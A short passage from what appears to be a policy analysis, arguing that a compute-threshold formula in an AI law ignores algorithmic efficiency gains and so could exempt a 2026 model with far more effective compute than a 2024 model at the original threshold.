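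The formula does not account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a 2026 model just below 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have about 45 times the effective compute of a 2024 model at the original threshold. The capped peg would exempt the 2026 model, so the law would cover it only if officials designated it.
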